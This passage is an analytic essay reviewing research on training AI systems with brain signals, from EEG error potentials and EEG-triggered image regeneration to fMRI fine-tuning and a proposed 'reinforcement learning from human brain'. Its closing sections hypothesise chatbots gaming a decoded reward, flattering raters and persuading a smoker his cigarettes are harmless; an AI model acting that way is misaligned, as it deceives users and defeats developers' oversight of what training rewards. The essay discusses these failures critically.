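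They suggest that researchers should study the concepts people use to evaluate things, such as honesty and helpfulness, because these help predict which new options people would endorse. Suppose the smoker wants to quit. If his reason is his health, he might welcome a safe nicotine product. If he promised his daughter he would give up nicotine, he would refuse it. A brain signal that measured only how much he values cigarettes overall could be identical in both cases, but asking him would probably reveal the difference. His answer could be a rationalisation, and the cocaine users show that people can be wrong about what drives their choices. But strong "wanting" in a scan would not show that the smoker was wrong about his reason for quitting, because people can crave cigarettes and still care more about keeping a promise.

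## Training AI systems on brain signals

Even if no brain signal is the smoker's true value, a developer could want to train an AI system on one. Training uses thousands of judgments, so a signal that is often wrong can be useful if its mistakes average out. Engineers have tried this mainly with robots. The studies that Donoso cites go back to 2010, and later work such as *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) used the same kind of signal to speed up learning.

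### Perceived mistakes as a reward

An *error-related potential* is a brief change in a person's EEG when they notice a mistake, even one made by a machine. The person doesn't have to do anything to produce it. If Nora asked a robot arm for tea and saw it reach for the coffee, electrodes on her scalp might detect her reaction.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these reactions to train a simulated arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. After the arm acts, a decoder examines two seconds of EEG and estimates the probability p that they contain an error potential. The arm then receives

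reward = 1 − p

plus the usual rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The learning algorithm adjusts the arm's behaviour to earn more, and the cycle repeats. The researchers had trained the decoder on other people's EEG, and its accuracy was typically between 70 and 90 per cent.

The researchers compared this reward with two others. One rewarded only finishing the task and avoiding collisions. The other added a detailed, hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. The table shows how often the arm succeeded at each stage of training.

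| Reward | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and collisions only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With decoded EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| With hand-designed path reward | 6% | 25% | 54% |

Kim and colleagues describe the EEG results as comparable to those with the hand-designed reward. Average success with EEG was 15 points lower at the end, but success varied so much between runs that it is hard to know how real the gap is. None of the three conditions used button presses, so the experiment does not show whether EEG teaches a robot faster or slower than explicit feedback.

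A bigger limitation is that the researchers replayed EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot. For these recordings to provide useful feedback on the arm's movements, the simulation presumably had to label each movement as correct or mistaken and replay a matching recording. If so, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from feedback as noisy as decoded EEG, but the programmers set the standard for a good movement.

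Such noisy feedback can still work. Suppose a decoder correctly identifies 80 per cent of mistakes and 80 per cent of correct movements, and gives a reward of 1 when it detects no mistake and 0 when it detects one. Correct movements then receive an average reward of 0.8 and mistakes 0.2, so over many attempts the arm can learn which movements are better.

Reacting to each detected mistake separately would work much less well. If one movement in ten is a mistake, the decoder correctly flags 8 per cent of all movements and wrongly flags 18 per cent, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. When the arm improves to one mistake in fifty, only about 8 per cent of the alarms are correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), earlier systems often treated error potentials as yes-or-no alarms, and many needed calibrating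 for each user.

Button presses are more accurate than EEG decoding, but they interrupt people and tire them. A majority vote over five independent reactions to the same movement would be right 94 per cent of the time with a decoder that is 80 per cent accurate, and 84 per cent of the time with one that is 70 per cent accurate. Whether EEG is worthwhile therefore depends on whether people can watch many more movements than they would be willing to label.

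Error potentials also provide only a narrow kind of information. They depend on what Nora thinks the robot is trying to do and on what she expects. If the robot spilled a little tea every day, her reaction might fade as she got used to it, even though she would still prefer a dry table.

### Using EEG to decide when to try again

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined EEG with language and image models. They aimed to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with the motor neurone disease ALS, but the participants in this first trial were healthy.

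Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated images, read what the image was supposed to show, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted the answer with 80.7 per cent accuracy from two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press. Accuracy may be lower in everyday use, because the researchers asked every question twice and excluded images on which a participant's answers differed, and those are the cases where a preference model would benefit most from extra information.

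Accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without the electrodes at the front of the head. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder relies on activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in judgment. But those electrodes are also the closest to the eyes, and eye movements produce electrical signals too. The decoder may instead be picking up differences in how people look at disappointing images.

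In the full system, an image model produces a picture and the decoder estimates the probability that the person is satisfied. If the estimate is below 50 per cent, a second model compares the picture with the original request, rewrites the instructions and asks for another picture. This can happen up to five times. The EEG doesn't train either model, since their weights never change. It also contains no information about what is wrong with the picture, which the second model has to infer.

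With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that satisfied people rose from 65 per cent on the first attempt to 92 per cent on the final one, and people rated the pictures higher after each round of feedback. With the older Stable Diffusion XL, the share rose from 3 to 28 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues did not test a system without the EEG, such as one that rewrote the instructions every time or at random, so the improvement could have come from the EEG, the rewriting or both.

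The EEG could in principle account for most of the gain with GPT-4o. Suppose rewriting achieves nothing, each new picture has an independent 65 per cent chance of satisfying the person, and the decoder is right 81 per cent of the time. Rejecting pictures that the decoder classes as unsatisfactory would still raise the final share of satisfactory pictures to about 89 per cent. But failures are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are much harder than others. A second model that corrects obvious errors could also produce a similar gain without any EEG.

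A button would be a better trigger for anyone who can press one, since the researchers trained the decoder to predict button presses. Even an imperfect decoder could be valuable for people who can't, but the researchers would first need another way to tell when those people are satisfied, such as eye movements, or a decoder that works on people whose data it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance is still limited without calibration for each person.

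### Fine-tuning language models on moral judgments

In another experiment, researchers trained the language models themselves on brain scans to see whether this would improve their moral reasoning. They used an existing fMRI dataset from MIT, in which people read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral actions, some of them accidental, and rated each action from 1 to 4.

The team fine-tuned four language models from the BERT family, all small by current standards. For each story, a model had to predict the reader's brain activity, which the team summarised as 1,024 numbers, one for each region in a map of the brain. Training reduced

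error = average of (predicted activity − measured activity)²

The team hoped that a model would have to represent the morally important parts of a story to predict how a brain responded to it. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with agreed answers, and compared them with models trained on ETHICS alone.

Adding the scans produced no consistent improvement across about 450 training runs. The best result was a gain of 2.5 percentage points for one model on one test set, which was within the margin of error. The team also tried four ways of choosing which moments of each scan to use, and none changed the conclusion.

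This is weak evidence against the idea, because the models do not seem to have learned much from the scans and so could hardly have benefited from them. Fine-tuning did not make their internal activity match the brain data any better. As the team noted, the fMRI signal is indirect, and fitting so many noisy numbers to one short summary of each story may have been too hard.

The experiment also left out the most relevant comparison here, between training on the scans and training on the ratings that participants had given every story. This would have shown whether the scans added anything to the ratings. The team prepared their code for this test but did not run it. Scoring the models on ETHICS is another problem, because its answers are human judgments. If brain data had corrected a mistake that people commonly make in such judgments, the model's score would have gone down.

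### Adding brain activity to the reward

Donoso proposes *reinforcement learning from human brain* (RLHB), an extension of the RLHF method that chatbot developers use. People would rate a model's answers as usual while EEG or fMRI recorded their brain activity. The recordings would cover the ventral striatum, vmPFC and OFC for value, and the amygdala and insula for emotion and salience. Eye-tracking could show which part of an answer someone was reading when a signal changed.

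Donoso adds a term for the brain to the usual RLHF objective, so the chatbot would learn to maximise the average of

r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x))

where x is a request, y an answer, r the score from the reward model and B the brain signal. π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and original versions of the chatbot give to the answer, and β sets the penalty for departing from the original.

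The weight given to the brain signal, α, can change which answer scores higher. Suppose answer 1 has a reward of 2 and a brain signal of 0, while answer 2 has a reward of 1.5 and a brain signal of 1. With α = 0.3, answer 1 scores higher, 2 to 1.8. With α = 0.6, answer 2 scores higher, 2.1 to 2. If developers chose the α that best predicted people's ratings, the brain signal would count only as far as it agreed with those ratings, so it could not correct them. To choose α in any other way, developers would have to decide when the brain signal should override people's ratings, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

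Some of Donoso's other suggestions avoid this problem. One is to use brain activity to estimate how confident a rater is, and to give confident ratings more weight. If careful ratings are right 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 60 per cent, a careful rating should count about five times as much. This requires a good measure of care or confidence, but not a brain signal that measures value. Response times might be a less expensive way to measure confidence, and developers could test both methods on the same raters.

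RLHB has no experimental results. Donoso presents it as a framework and says he is not trying to show that any particular algorithm works. He mentions the trial by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence, but their EEG signal only triggered another attempt and was never used in a reward model. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, which has an interest in the idea.

The 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues is more ambitious and aims to infer the brain's own reward functions. RLHB needs only a score for each answer, which can be useful even if it works only for the kinds of answer people have rated. A reward function has to work in situations nobody has recorded, so errors in interpreting dopamine signals, for example, would matter more.

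Even a perfect account of the brain's rewards would need editing, because the roadmap proposes leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. Developers would need some standard other than presence in the brain to judge which rewards are desirable. Good and bad rewards might also be hard to separate, since a wish for other people's approval can make someone generous or domineering.

### What brain data cost

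Donoso adopts the roadmap's suggestion that brain data are worth using when they become cheaper than behavioural data or when behaviour cannot reveal the information. The EEG trial suggests that the first condition has not yet been met. Each participant spent about an hour and a half in the laboratory and judged 130 images, of which the researchers used at most 100 to train and test the decoders. Each of those examples already came with behavioural data in the form of a button press.

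A decoded reaction also contains less information than the press. For a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, a label that is right with probability q provides

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits

A label that is always right provides one bit of information about a person's answer. A reaction decoded with 80.7 per cent accuracy provides 0.29 bits, so it would take more than three decoded reactions to match one press.

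Donoso expects that adding EEG to an existing rating session would raise its cost only slightly, which may be true of the equipment. But if raters still press the button, a decoder that predicts the press adds no information. EEG is worth the extra cost only if it contains useful information that the press does not, such as how strongly the person feels. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

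Scans are much more expensive, though Donoso describes their cost only as high. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) pooled eight fMRI datasets to train and test a model of the brain at Meta. The datasets contained 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people in 5,094 sessions. At the pace of the EEG trial, people could have made about 97,000 judgments in the same time without a scanner. Most of the scans were recorded while people watched films or listened to stories, so they contain few judgments of value.

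The amount of brain data may matter less than it seems. Donoso points out that researchers have improved language and hearing models with scans of only six or eight people. However, those models learned from brain regions that process words and sounds, where responses probably vary less between people than preferences do.

### Predicted brain responses

Because scans are expensive, Donoso suggests that a model could predict the brain signal instead. One candidate is d'Ascoli and colleagues' TRIBE v2, which processes video, sound and text with existing AI models and predicts the fMRI response across the brain.

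In one dataset with especially clear scans, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the figure for the median participant's own scan. Researchers planning an experiment could therefore use the model in place of some scans.

For someone modelling Nora's preferences, the prediction has a basic limitation. Without any scans of Nora, it can be written as

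predicted activity = h(video, sound, text)

The right-hand side contains no information about Nora. The model would make the same prediction for Ben, who hates tea, and for Nora after she had stopped liking it. Using this prediction as B in Donoso's formula would therefore add a guess about how people in general respond, based on the people in the original scans, without adding a new measurement of Ben or Nora.

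Such a prediction could still be useful, as in the forecasts of what large groups choose. But developers would have to show that it improves on a reward model trained on ordinary ratings, which can use the same text and images. If the original scans contain little information about value, predicting brain signals from them can't add that information.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also adapted TRIBE v2 to individuals, using up to an hour of each person's scans, which made its predictions for them more accurate. A model adapted to Nora would contain information about her, but all of it would come from those scans, so nobody could learn how her tastes had changed a year later by generating more predictions.

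TRIBE v2 has other weaknesses as a measure of value. Its predictions are two to three times less accurate for structures deep in the brain, where the NAcc lies, than for the cortex. It also treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model people making choices. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), an early test, found that neither the model's overall predicted activity nor its predictions for the vmPFC and nearby cortex could identify the moments of a video that viewers replayed. This test is demanding because most successful forecasts from real scans compare whole songs or projects instead of moments, and people may replay a moment because they missed what someone said.

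### Optimising against a decoder

A decoder that works well on ordinary answers may fail once a system is trained to raise the decoder's output. Training will reinforce whatever increases the decoded signal, even if it doesn't benefit the person.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, show how easily this can happen with predicted activity. They started from a random image and changed it in 3,000 small steps, each chosen to raise TRIBE v2's prediction for a region that responds to faces. To keep the image from raising predictions across the whole brain, they subtracted the average prediction for all other regions.

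The resulting images contained eyes, noses and mouths in odd arrangements. The highest-scoring one had a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a real face. When the researchers allowed colour, the program added a fine pink and green texture that raised the prediction without making the image look more like a face. Still images optimised for a region that responds to movement scored even higher, at 0.49.

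Bladon and Bent did not scan anyone looking at these images, so the real face region might respond far less than TRIBE v2 predicts, which would mean the optimisation had exploited an error in the model. Even if the region did respond four times as strongly, as predicted, the image would not be a better face. A system trained to raise a value signal could go wrong in the same two ways. The experiment did not involve value or measure anyone's welfare, so it is evidence only that a predictor's output can be pushed far above its level for natural images.

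Random error does less damage. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers, whose values are normally distributed, and shows the user the one with the highest score. If the score measured value perfectly, the chosen answer would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If the score were as noisy as the snack decoders, the chosen answer would be about 0.9 standard deviations better, so the user would still benefit, but less than half as much.

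Systematic error can remove the gain completely. Imagine that a chatbot can divide ten units of effort between making an answer useful and making it exciting, and that

decoded signal = usefulness + 2 × excitement

A fully useful answer scores 10, while an exciting but useless one scores 20, the highest possible score. The developers would see the signal double, but the user would get no benefit. If the decoder relied on activity related to "wanting", the chatbot could also learn to produce answers that people crave without enjoying them.

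Ratings can fail in the same way, with flattery in place of excitement. A chatbot trained on ratings will flatter users if that raises its score more than being useful does. Which method fails sooner depends on how strongly each score responds to irrelevant features and how easily the system can produce them. No experiment described here optimised the same system against both brain signals and ratings.

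Ratings have two practical advantages over brain signals. A person who realises that a chatbot has been flattering them can give it a lower rating, but may be unable to suppress an automatic brain response. Developers can also correct the reward model by collecting new ratings of the answers that training produces, whereas correcting a decoder this way would mean bringing people back to the laboratory. The penalty β in Donoso's formula would limit how far the chatbot could exploit either kind of score, but it would also limit real improvements.

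A rater can't easily fake an automatic brain response, so using one would help when people give the answers they think they ought to give. It would not help with mistakes that the rater fails to notice. If a chatbot convinced a smoker that his brand of cigarettes was harmless, he would give the answer a good rating, and his EEG would contain no error potential.
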